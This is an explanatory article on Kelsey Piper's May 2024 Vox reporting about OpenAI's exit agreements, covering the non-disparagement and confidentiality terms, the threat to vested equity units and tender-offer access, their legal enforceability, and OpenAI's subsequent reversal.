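# Kelsey Piper's Vox reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements (May 2024)

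## What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, and how it became public

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The promise was part of the exit agreement, formally titled "General Release and Separation Agreement". Piper's first article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), came out on 17 May. Her second, published the following week, reproduced leaked contracts and emails. By then OpenAI was apologising and dropping the terms.

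Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that is funded by grants and so focuses less on audience numbers. She had covered OpenAI since 2018. In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, she told the writer Patrick McKenzie that many other journalists regarded the company's talk of transforming the world as the sort of thing founders say to raise money. She took it seriously, so she watched OpenAI more closely than she watched other tech firms.

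By May 2024, OpenAI was worth an estimated $80 billion, but a nonprofit still controlled it. Its stated aim was to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefit everyone. Its leaders had said they would slow down, miss out on profits or allow outside oversight if that aim required it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Piper in 2019 that OpenAI wanted "broad input" on how to govern the technology. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Bloomberg in 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November, but he soon returned and most of the directors resigned.

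### Why vested equity counts as pay already received

Technology companies often pay a large part of wages in equity, which the employee earns gradually through a process called vesting. McKenzie explained that the company typically hands over the whole grant at the start but keeps a right to buy most of it back, which lapses over time. On one common schedule, four years with a "one-year cliff", no shares vest until day 365, when a quarter of the grant vests. A further forty-eighth then vests each month for three years. Anyone who leaves early loses whatever has not vested, an ordinary loss that people who join such companies expect. A researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a rival AI company, after four months and left with no stock there, because employees had to stay six months before any of it vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

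People in the industry, McKenzie said, regard vested equity as "pretty close to salary that has arrived in your bank account". Not everyone in the business has always shared this custom. Some employees receive options, or rights to buy shares at a set price, and companies used to make them decide whether to buy as soon as they left. Someone without, say, $150,000 available could lose most of several years' pay. McKenzie recalled an essay in which a partner at the venture capital firm a16z argued that such losses were good because they left more for the remaining owners. McKenzie calls it a moral failing whenever an employee doesn't get the value of vested equity. He was describing the custom in general, as he has friends at OpenAI and declined to comment on its contract.

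OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs), a claim on the company's future profits, instead of ordinary shares. Its documents call them "Units". Piper told McKenzie that OpenAI's pay agreements treated PPUs much as other tech companies treat equity, and that the company encouraged staff to think of them that way. For many employees, PPUs made up most of their pay.

Holders of PPUs could not sell them freely, which is normal at a private company. They could turn them into money through a tender offer, in which the company lines up buyers and lets current and former staff sell. OpenAI held these at irregular intervals and forbade participants to reveal even that one had taken place. With no stock market listing in prospect, Piper thought tender offers were in many cases the only plausible way to sell. Vested equity can stay out of reach for a long time even when nobody disputes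 who owns it. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described a former OpenAI researcher, Ho, who had just founded a company and was trying not to think about his "locked-up" OpenAI equity. Deciding who may join a tender offer therefore gives a company a good deal of power over vested units, even if it cancels none of them.

### What the exit agreement combined

People discussing the affair often called the whole contract an "NDA", which obscures what was objectionable about it. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep specified information secret. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with information that is true or already public. Someone bound only by an NDA can still call the company reckless if they reveal no secrets, but the same remark would breach a non-disparagement clause. In a general release, the signer gives up legal claims against the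 employer, which does not restrict speech.

OpenAI's exit agreement contained all of these, and its NDA also covered the existence of the exit agreement, so a listener could not tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had promised not to voice them. In a thread started by the pseudonymous user simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, one commenter defended NDAs as standard and said he had signed about three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk. He thought non-disparagement agreements were far worse, and secret ones bad enough to disqualify a person from any role in which others might read silence about an organisation as a good sign. Another commenter replied that outsiders cannot check how far an NDA reaches when it covers its own existence, and that people unsure of their legal position tend to share almost nothing.

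Companies commonly pay departing workers to keep quiet. American law often doesn't require severance pay, so an employer can attach conditions to it. McKenzie gave the example of a company that offers six months' salary to a laid-off worker who returns the laptop and agrees not to talk about the layoff. A worker who refuses gives up the severance but keeps everything already earned.

OpenAI itself made at least one offer closer to this pattern. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, just before his equity reached its one-year cliff, so he did not yet own any of it. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises Aschenbrenner's account that the company offered him the equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed the exit documents, and that he refused.

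The company offered staff with vested PPUs nothing new for signing, and those who refused might lose what they already owned. Piper told McKenzie that she disapproves even of paid silence, because society benefits when former employees can speak, but she doubted the story would have "caught fire" without the threat to vested equity. A well-paid AI researcher can turn down severance and find another job, but would find it much harder to give up millions of dollars already counted as savings.

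### The resignations and the silence

On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that let ChatGPT hold a spoken conversation. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the next day, as did Jan Leike. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever wrote a warm farewell and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely, while Leike wrote only "I resigned."

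Sutskever and Leike were among seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI within six months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI: Exodus*. OpenAI had fired two of them, saying they had leaked confidential information. Few of those who had left said much about why. William Saunders, who had worked on superalignment and resigned in February, answered "no comment" when someone asked him why. Observers speculated that the departures were a purge after Altman's return, or a protest against a secret and dangerous project.

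Leike explained his departure on Friday, 17 May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Piper published the same day and attributed the others' silence to the exit agreement. This is persuasive as a general explanation, because the agreement forbade criticism of the company, but it proves less about any one person. Leike either had not signed or criticised OpenAI despite signing, and Sutskever may have meant what he wrote.

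### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME, and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. In a statement that thezvi reprinted, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it", and he then told the company that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. OpenAI accepted his decision.

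He wrote on LessWrong that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't sure what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a little. Although he refused to sign, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo speculated about why so few people had refused to sign before him. Several of his friends had signed on their last day without reading the whole document. He recalled that the warning about equity was near the top and the promise not to criticise came a couple of pages later. He guessed that others noticed the clause but reasoned that OpenAI would never dare enforce it, so they could sign and still criticise the company later. He found that argument strong himself. He also didn't know whether such terms were standard and was afraid of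 breaking the law by accident. He expected a small news story and some sympathy from people who work on AI safety.

He wrote in simeon_c's thread that the equity was hard to value but "probably would have been about 85%" of his family's net worth, at least. Another user asked whether he meant that the family had $100 and he had given up $85, or that the family had $15 and he had given up $85. "The latter," he replied. The 85% is therefore a share of the family's total wealth including the equity, which by his estimate was worth between five and six times everything else they owned. TIME later put the equity's value at approximately $2 million.

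Kokotajlo believed he had given up his vested equity, but OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's. Both can be true, because he resigned in April. If the 60 days ran from his departure, they ended no earlier than May 31, two weeks after Piper's first article, and OpenAI had changed course before any cancellation was due. simeon_c later commented that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to "give back" the units, which describes the outcome for Kokotajlo but does not establish that the company had ever taken them. Either way, the risk was real to him when he refused to sign, since he could not know that OpenAI would back down.

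His comments drew attention before many readers understood them. One participant in the thread assumed he must have lost unvested equity, the ordinary consequence of quitting, and later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". The 85% figure spread widely on Twitter. simeon_c thought Piper had probably taken early hints from the discussion, and asked her to confirm or deny it. Piper told McKenzie she had already heard rumours of a restrictive non-disparagement agreement years earlier. She was shocked by how OpenAI got people to sign, which she learned only when she began digging in 2024.

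### The article of 17 May

Piper wrote that she had seen the exit agreement. It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the NDA existed violated it. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. She named one witness, Kokotajlo, who had confirmed publicly that he left without signing. She wrote that he "had to surrender" the money, which goes a little further than the evidence, for the reason given above. The article did not reproduce the contract, so on that first day readers had to rely on her description.

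Piper argued that the agreements undermined accountability. OpenAI said its technology could transform or endanger the whole world, and that it therefore welcomed outside oversight. Overseers need information, and the people who know most about a company are those who have worked there. A company that makes them promise lifelong silence when they leave withholds that information, whatever its mission statement says.

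Piper's argument holds against the non-disparagement clause, which applies even to opinions that reveal no secret. A defender of OpenAI could say that any company has secrets to protect and that AI models may be dangerous in the wrong hands, but those reasons would justify only an NDA. Her argument about motives was weaker. She wrote that OpenAI's leaders "probably never intended" the world to have much input, but a harsh contract cannot show that by itself. Lawyers might equally have written it without any executive weighing it against the company's ideals. After the documents became public, people also disputed who had known about the terms.

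Vox updated the article several times up to the evening of 18 May. The version Piper sent to newsletter subscribers already contained the claims about the exit agreement and the full argument. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied its central passage onto his blog on 17 May. The newsletter's only account of OpenAI's side was a note in parentheses that the company had not responded to a request for comment.

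An OpenAI spokesperson later sent a statement that the company had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity, and would not do so if people declined to sign a release or a non-disparagement agreement. Piper's sources close to the company told her that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The last addition to the article covered a post that Altman published that Saturday afternoon, in which he acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said the company was already changing the wording.

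## What the leaked contracts, letters and emails show

Vox published Piper's second article on 22 May 2024. It drew on hundreds of leaked pages and reproduced the ones that mattered most to the public. The next day Vox added three versions of the exit documents.

The evidence was this good because a few departing employees got OpenAI's replies in writing. Piper told McKenzie that when the company's human resources staff suggested a phone call, these employees said they would rather discuss it by email. They listed the terms they objected to and offered to sign at once if OpenAI sent a version without them. This skews the evidence a little, because the emails come from people who resisted and reveal more about how OpenAI treated them than about the larger number who seem to have signed without objecting.

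Piper also consulted four experts in employment and labour law, because OpenAI had told one departing employee that it was doing things "by the book". One of them, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". A week after the article, Vox's parent company, Vox Media, announced a content and product partnership with OpenAI.

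### The separation letter and the exit agreement

OpenAI (2024) sent an employee who resigned a letter headed "Notice of Change in Employment Status". Most of it covers routine matters such as final pay, health insurance and the return of the laptop. But it also states that anyone with vested Units is "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The letter declares the departing employee a "Withdrawn Member", a status with large consequences under the rules of the company that held the equity. Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, signed the letter. Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed for OpenAI GP, the entity that managed the holding company.

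The exit agreement, which chief operating officer Brad Lightcap signed for OpenAI, included a promise not to criticise the company. Nothing in the letter indicated such a promise.

Exit agreements normally begin with what the employee will get. OpenAI's agreement promised only that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested" by the last day of work. It offered no severance and no additional Units. Piper described reading this as the first of three "whoa" moments in her reporting.

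In return, the employee gave up almost every legal claim against OpenAI, including those for discrimination, unpaid benefits, defamation and retaliation against whistleblowers. The employee also promised not to interfere with the company's relationships with its staff, suppliers or investors. The employee could still give information to government agencies but waived any money they might receive for it. Securities regulators object to such waivers.

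The non-disparagement clause forbade "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone outside the company "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It had no end date and no exception for true statements. A signer could argue that a mild technical disagreement was not calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, but few people would want to risk their savings to test that argument. The clause exempted rights under federal labour law that an employee cannot sign away.

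Piper had reported that signers could not even acknowledge the agreement. The published version is worded slightly differently. It required signers to keep its "terms and monetary settlement amount" confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. The practical effect is much the same, because a former employee who cited the non-disparagement clause to explain a refusal to comment would have disclosed one of the terms.

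Former employees who signed could still lose their Units. If OpenAI established that one of them had broken the agreement, it could recover the equity as well as its legal costs. Someone who signed to protect $2 million could therefore still lose it over something they later told a reporter.

OpenAI left two paragraphs of the agreement intentionally blank, and one clause refers to "non-competition" obligations "set forth in this Agreement" that appear nowhere else in it. The agreement looks like a standard form that somebody had adapted more than once, but that is an inference. None of the published papers identifies who drafted the terms. Lightcap's signature shows that he had authority to bind OpenAI, but it doesn't show that he wrote or studied the terms.

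### Seven days or sixty

The separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release. The exit agreement that followed became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days.

Two email exchanges in Vox show OpenAI holding people to the shorter, seven-day period. In the spring of 2024, an employee asked for another week to review the long legal document, and a representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks to understand it and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that this was "true for everyone". Piper also reported that requests for time to get legal advice met significant resistance.

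Read literally, a leaver who missed the seven-day deadline lost only the chance to sign that copy of the agreement, since the Units were not due for cancellation until day 60. OpenAI could have sent a fresh copy on day eight, but the emails contained no assurance that it would, and only OpenAI could supply a release that it would accept. In *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), thezvi wrote that OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone challenged it. If so, the deadline pressured people who did not know they could challenge it.

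Piper wrote that most former employees gave in. She based this on her interviews and a selection of emails. The documents don't show how many people received the agreement, signed it or refused.

### The rules of the holding company

OpenAI's staff held their equity through holding companies named Aestas. The leaked rules for one of them, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023), are the legal source of the threats in the letters. Piper read the agreement because OpenAI had cited it to a former employee as the basis of its authority. She scrolled to the signature page to see who had set this up and found three signatures, all Sam Altman's. That Sunday night, she wrote to her boss to ask for a brief call.

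The threat to cancel equity is in Section 7.5(c), under which a withdrawn member's Units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero" unless the member delivers "a general release of claims" within 60 days. The cancellation takes effect from the day of departure, so the leaver must also pay back anything received on the Units in the meantime. Cancellation is the default and requires no decision by the company.

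Another provision, 7.5(d), let the company cancel Units "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company". Piper summarised it as applying to any employee whom OpenAI dismissed. The text is narrower in one way, because it covers only members removed on listed grounds, such as misconduct amounting to "Cause" or a breach of the rules on who may hold Units. But those grounds include the company deciding in good faith that someone's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A former employee who planned to criticise OpenAI publicly could reasonably worry about that phrase.

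OpenAI also had the right to buy out anyone who had left, at any time and at its own discretion, for cash equal to "Fair Market Value". CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that this alarmed former staff because, on receiving their Units, they had filed tax forms putting the grant's fair market value at $0. They asked OpenAI whether it could take their stock for nothing. A tax value on the day of the grant does not fix the value years later, and OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0. The published documents show that OpenAI had given itself the power to cancel Units and had told people it might use it, but none of them records a cancellation.

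Gizmodo wrote that the leaked papers suggested Altman had known about the terms, contrary to what he said. His signatures prove that he approved the agreement, but not that he read section 7.5(c), which is on page 51. He signed once for the manager and twice on behalf of the members, for whom OpenAI GP acted as attorney, so the three signatures don't mean he reviewed the agreement three times. Chief executives sign long documents on their lawyers' advice, although one might expect a clause that could wipe out employees' pay to be discussed.

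### The threat to block sales

One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer to challenge the agreement. OpenAI did not defend its claim that it could cancel his Units. It sent new documents that instead warned that without a signature, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other sales the company arranged. CNBC later saw the same wording, along with a requirement that sellers comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". That requirement would let the company judge a former employee's conduct before each sale.

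The holding company's rules barred members from transferring their Units without its consent. The rules also let the manager decide who could take part in a tender offer, how much they could sell, when and at what price.

Suppose an employee named Dana leaves with $2 million in vested Units. If she signs the exit agreement, she keeps them and can sell at the next tender offer open to former staff, but she can never again criticise OpenAI in a way that might harm it. CNBC reported that in at least two past tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Under the same limit, Dana could sell all her Units if there were enough buyers.

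If Dana refuses and OpenAI carries out its threat to cancel, she has nothing after 60 days. If she refuses and OpenAI instead bars her from tender offers, her account still shows $2 million. She cannot sell at the company's events, and she cannot find her own buyer, because OpenAI can withhold consent. She could wait for profits, but the holding company's agreement warns on its cover that it "may never make a profit" and owes members no effort to do so. Her remaining hope is that OpenAI one day lists on a stock market or changes its mind. Say she gives that a one-in-ten chance, ten years away, at today's price. At a discount rate of 10% a year, her Units are now worth

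$2,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $77,000.

A more optimistic employee would estimate a higher value, and a rising share price would increase it a great deal. But Dana can't pay a mortgage with any of these estimates, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back her vested equity. Piper found the company's early assurances inadequate mainly for this reason.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever shut anyone out in this way, or who authorised the warning. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". As thezvi noted, this did not address people who had refused to sign. In June a spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had received offers to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. But the company decided who was eligible, so this answer does not rule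 out exclusions.

Even former staff in good standing typically sold months after current staff, and those who had joined competitors had to sell through separate transactions. OpenAI explained that the law required it to share sensitive financial information with everyone in the same tender offer. CNBC (2024) reported that later that month the company promised former employees, including those working for competitors, the same sales limits as current staff, and said it would not force redemptions. Current staff would still have priority if too many people wanted to sell. Fortune (2024) found that OpenAI used the looser rules in a tender offer that December.

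### Would the exit agreement have held up?

A contract normally requires each side to give something in return for what it gets, which lawyers call consideration. If the Units already belonged to the employee, letting the employee keep them seems to give nothing in return for the non-disparagement promise. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore argued that the promise was "completely unenforceable". The writer relied on general principles of contract law, had not seen the documents and warned that California law might differ.

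The documents support a better reply from OpenAI than the post allowed for. Staff never held their Units unconditionally. The holding company's rules already required them to sign a release to keep the Units, so an employee who signed one was carrying out an existing agreement. This is a decent argument for the release of legal claims, but it works for the non-disparagement clause only if the existing agreement included a lifelong ban on criticism.

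The text of section 7.5(c) makes it hard to argue that OpenAI could require a permanent ban on criticism. It calls for a general release of claims about matters "up to and including the time of" departure. A promise about future speech is not a claim and does not concern the past. OpenAI could point to the requirement that the release be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", but those words are more naturally read as giving it control over how the release was drafted. If they allowed the company to add any demand it liked, vested Units would have been worth only what OpenAI chose to leave people. The same section forbids the company to use the release to reduce a leaver's rights over anything that happens after departure, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban on criticism.

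The caveats in the forum post matter more for people who had signed. People are legally presumed to have read what they sign, and according to the post, OpenAI's staff probably could not plead that they had no power to negotiate, since AI researchers have plenty. They may have that power when choosing between job offers, but the argument is less convincing for someone with seven days to save most of their wealth. Signers had also declared that they acted "without any duress" and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to, though the emails about deadlines would have helped them contest this. The other caveat was that even a small new benefit to the employee could have made the employee's promise binding. The post's example was a promise by OpenAI not to disparage the employee in return, which the published agreement does not contain.

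Some of the paperwork was less unusual than the reaction to it implied. Before reading Piper's article, a lawyer who wrote such employment agreements contacted thezvi to defend OpenAI. The lawyer thought that anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, that it would be surprising if Anthropic did not use one, and that people who sign without legal advice have themselves to blame. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" over share sales but was far from alone, since private companies usually keep wide discretion over repurchases.

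*OpenAI Fallout* reports that even the lawyer who defended the company objected to two things. The lawyer considered a seven-day deadline highly unusual and unacceptable, and said 21 days would have been closer to normal and would have left time to find a lawyer. The other objection, that a "release of claims" should not turn into a secret, lifelong ban on criticism, is the contract-law problem again.

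Federal labour law offers a separate basis for challenging the agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces employees' right to act together over pay and conditions, held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with overbroad secrecy and non-disparagement terms, even if the employee doesn't sign. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that the ruling protects non-supervisory staff, including those without a union. In a case described in Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026), the unlawful clause banned "any disparaging or defamatory remarks", with no time limit and no exception for legally protected speech. OpenAI's clause also had no time limit, but it did exempt protected rights, so the company would have had a better defence.

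OpenAI's agreements might have run into trouble even under the older, looser test. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, an administrative judge applying that test had approved the hospital's agreements partly because they "did not impact their previously accrued benefits". Vested Units look very much like a previously accrued benefit, so that reason might not have applied to OpenAI.

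The 2023 ruling may not last. The board applied it again on 7 April 2026, in a case against the retailer Prime Communications, but Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* attributes this to the lack of the three-member majority that the board traditionally needs to overturn a precedent. The board's general counsel has since put severance agreements first on a list of precedents she wants to challenge when a suitable case arises, according to Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. The Senate then confirmed a third Republican member (Law360, *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*). The enlarged majority first used its votes in a decision on disciplining workers who lose their temper on picket lines (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*), which left the severance ruling in place.

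Labour law would have protected only part of what former OpenAI staff might want to say, because it covers speech about pay, benefits and working conditions, including safety at work. A researcher who warned colleagues about the equity terms would have a strong claim to protection, but the claim would be weaker for one who told the public that OpenAI was building dangerous systems, because that danger has little to do with conditions in the office. The ruling would not have protected managers.

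No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's exit agreements, and the company withdrew the disputed terms before any publicly known case tested them. A signer would have struggled to get a public ruling because the agreement sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco. Each side would pay half the cost of arbitration, and the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees.

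## OpenAI's explanations and promises, checked against the evidence

OpenAI conceded a little more with each statement it made between 17 and 23 May 2024. On Friday 17 May, its spokesperson only assured Piper that vested equity was safe. The next day, Altman admitted that there had been a provision for cancelling it. In his post, much of which Vox reprinted, he wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign an exit agreement. He also wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and that his team had been fixing the paperwork "over the past month or so".

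Altman also said that former employees who were worried about an agreement they had signed could contact him and "we'll fix that too". The offer was awkward because someone afraid of retaliation would have had to tell the chief executive that they might want to criticise the company, and anyone who kept quiet would have stayed under the old terms.

Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, also apologized in a message to staff that leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. He wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and took the blame for the delay. On Wednesday 22 May he, Altman and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Vox published the leaked documents the same day. By that evening OpenAI had sent Vox a fuller statement,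 promising to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On Thursday it sent former employees a memo to the same effect.

Altman's Saturday apology had not gone nearly as far. OpenAI may have acted because the documents were coming out or because its staff were angry, and the timing fits either explanation.

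### Did anyone lose vested equity?

No public evidence contradicts OpenAI's claim that it never clawed back vested equity. Kokotajlo thought he had lost his, but he still had time left in the 60 days allowed for signing. The claim is a weaker defence than it sounds, though, because most departing employees appear to have signed, so OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat against them.

On 22 May OpenAI added that it had taken no equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". But the holding company's rules automatically cancelled a departing employee's equity if they didn't sign within 60 days. Either OpenAI had waived the rule for somebody, or nobody had yet passed the deadline without signing, so the rule had not yet applied to anyone. A waiver would be to OpenAI's credit, but others deciding whether to sign could not have known about it.

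Altman's promise about the future at first covered people who refused to sign. He didn't specifically mention those who signed and later criticised OpenAI, although the exit agreement let the company recover their equity too. He may have meant to include them when he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Some readers on LessWrong wondered whether the phrase covered PPUs, which are not ordinary shares, and one gave a 50% chance that OpenAI would avoid clarifying this.

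OpenAI cleared up both points within five days. In the memo, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company promised not to cancel "any vested units", "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". Bloomberg interpreted the promise as protecting people who spoke out about OpenAI.

### What Altman knew

By "I did not know this was happening", Altman may have meant that he didn't know staff were telling departing employees they could lose their equity, or that he didn't know OpenAI's documents allowed it. His signature on the holding company's agreement conflicts with the second meaning. It is weaker evidence against the first, since other executives signed the published letters and exit agreements.

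Kwon's date of 2019 slightly supports the possibility that Altman signed without reading the clause. If lawyers had copied the clause from an older version into the amended agreement of April 2023, they would have had no new term to point out to him. This is a guess, because the leaked agreement is the 2023 version, not an earlier one.

Paul Crowley, a commentator on Twitter, passed on another argument he had heard in Altman's defence, that the terms were so bad that exposure and outrage were practically inevitable, so someone as strategic as Altman would never have knowingly set himself up for them. Thezvi replied that he no longer gave much weight to arguments that someone wouldn't do something because it would be stupid. He added that most companies with such agreements never see them exposed, and that OpenAI's might still have been secret if Kokotajlo had signed. This is a good reply,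 since by Kwon's own dating the provision had lasted about five years before the public heard of it.

thezvi argued that lawyers don't add this sort of clause without consulting anyone. Critics also asked how Altman could have thought that one departing employee after another promised lifelong silence for nothing in return. That is a strong objection only if he knew about the promises, and he did not say in his post whether he did.

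Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us" but did not answer the question. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted his signature. Companies facing possible lawsuits often stay quiet on their lawyers' advice, so the lack of answers is only weak evidence against Altman, but it left his denial without supporting detail.

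Kwon is in a harder position than Altman. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) lists him among the executives who signed separation agreements containing the NDA. In the papers Vox published, his signature is only on the separation letter, but that letter stated the threat to equity in one plain sentence. He may have signed it as a routine form, but he was the company's general counsel, and one would expect him to know its standard exit terms better than almost anyone.

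Piper found it "hard to understand" how the executive team could have signed such papers without realising what was going on. Altman and Kwon had every opportunity to know, though Altman's denial is easier to believe about the daily pressure on departing employees than about the clause's existence.

### When OpenAI found the problem

Altman said the repair began about a month before his statement, and Kwon said the problem was discovered about a month before his, which puts both in mid-April 2024. But according to thezvi, OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating the documents in April. Perhaps somebody noticed in February and Kwon's team learned of it only later, but no published statement explains the difference.

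Neither date fits well with the paperwork. Piper presented exit papers dated 29 April, signed by Lightcap, that still contained the old terms. That is eleven days after 18 April, which was exactly a month before Altman's post, and at least 60 days after any date in February.

OpenAI could have stopped threatening departing employees without redrafting the contract, for which eleven days is not long. A short email could have told them that their vested equity was safe whether or not they signed. Kokotajlo, who left in April, believed his was safe only if he signed.

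It is also unclear what the team was fixing. In his post, Altman regretted the provision on cancelling equity and promised that nobody would lose equity for refusing a non-disparagement agreement, but he did not say that OpenAI would stop asking for one. OpenAI announced that change four days later, so the fix already under way when he posted may have been much smaller than the eventual reversal.

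### What the memo granted

In the memo of 23 May, OpenAI told each former employee that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep their vested Units. This understated the letter, which had said signing was "required". The memo then promised not to cancel the Units. Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*, which quotes CNBC's report, adds that OpenAI promised not to enforce non-solicitation terms, which typically bar departing employees from recruiting former colleagues.

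Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing only "a majority" of past employees from their non-disparagement obligations, because the company had excepted anyone with a mutual agreement. Piper later wrote that this exception covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. An ordinary reason to treat mutual agreements differently is that each side has received a promise in exchange for its own. But departing employees usually need seniority to obtain one, so the exception probably covered some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI was run.

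Thezvi doubted that the memo was legally binding. Former employees had given nothing in return for it, he was unsure whether its author had authority to bind OpenAI, and the company had written only that it did not "intend" to enforce the old terms, an intention that could change. His objection is reasonable but perhaps a little too pessimistic, because American courts will sometimes enforce a promise that someone has reasonably relied on, even if they gave nothing for it. A former employee who criticised OpenAI after receiving the memo would have had a decent defence if the company sued. A signed amendment to the contract would still have been more reassuring.

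### Did the release reach everyone?

Only a few former employees publicly confirmed receiving the memo. Some people on LessWrong suspected that OpenAI had released ordinary staff but quietly left prominent safety researchers under the old terms. The suspicion was hard to disprove because anyone still bound by the secrecy terms could not have said so.

Piper wrote in the discussion that she was "quite confident" the release was widespread. She had been in touch with around half a dozen former employees before the announcement, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them, as did many others. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive it, but in every case she knew of, they could get released by writing to OpenAI's HR department.

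The six reports of a release in her first group make a widespread failure to release former staff unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. If OpenAI had left out a third of former staff at random, the chance that six people would all report a release would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. If it had left out a tenth, the chance would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

The doubters mostly feared that OpenAI had chosen whom not to release, a possibility this calculation does not cover. Piper answered that her contacts had no obvious trait in common that the company could have used to select them for release. She also thought that breaking the promise would be unpopular, hard to hide and of little benefit to OpenAI, and that anyone still bound would probably have contacted her anonymously.

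Piper's critics found it strange that people in policy jobs, whose independence was in question, did not announce that they were free to criticize OpenAI. A former employee who had received the email said that most people did not want to attach themselves to a controversy or had no wish to disparage OpenAI anyway, that others were still working out what to say, and that some legal ambiguity remained. Piper added that not everyone had necessarily signed an agreement, since Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, had never been offered one.

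Some people did speak, including Gretchen Krueger, who had resigned on 14 May and soon after the reversal publicly criticised OpenAI's failures to take responsibility. On the whole, Piper's account is the more convincing, although people who left before 2019 and never heard about the release might not have known to ask for it.

### Control over tender offers

As thezvi noticed, the memo did not mention tender offers, so a former employee who kept every Unit could still worry about being unable to sell them. One former employee wrote to OpenAI in late May to ask whether it would exclude people from tender events "under any circumstances", and whether it would ever force them to sell at fair market value. He had received no answer when CNBC reported on the matter in June. OpenAI told CNBC that it was responding to individual inquiries.

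The apologies did not satisfy everyone at OpenAI. An employee who resigned in early June wrote on the company's Slack that "after fully hearing leadership's responses, my trust in them has been completely broken". The employee asked Altman how he expected people to trust him with AGI when he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff.

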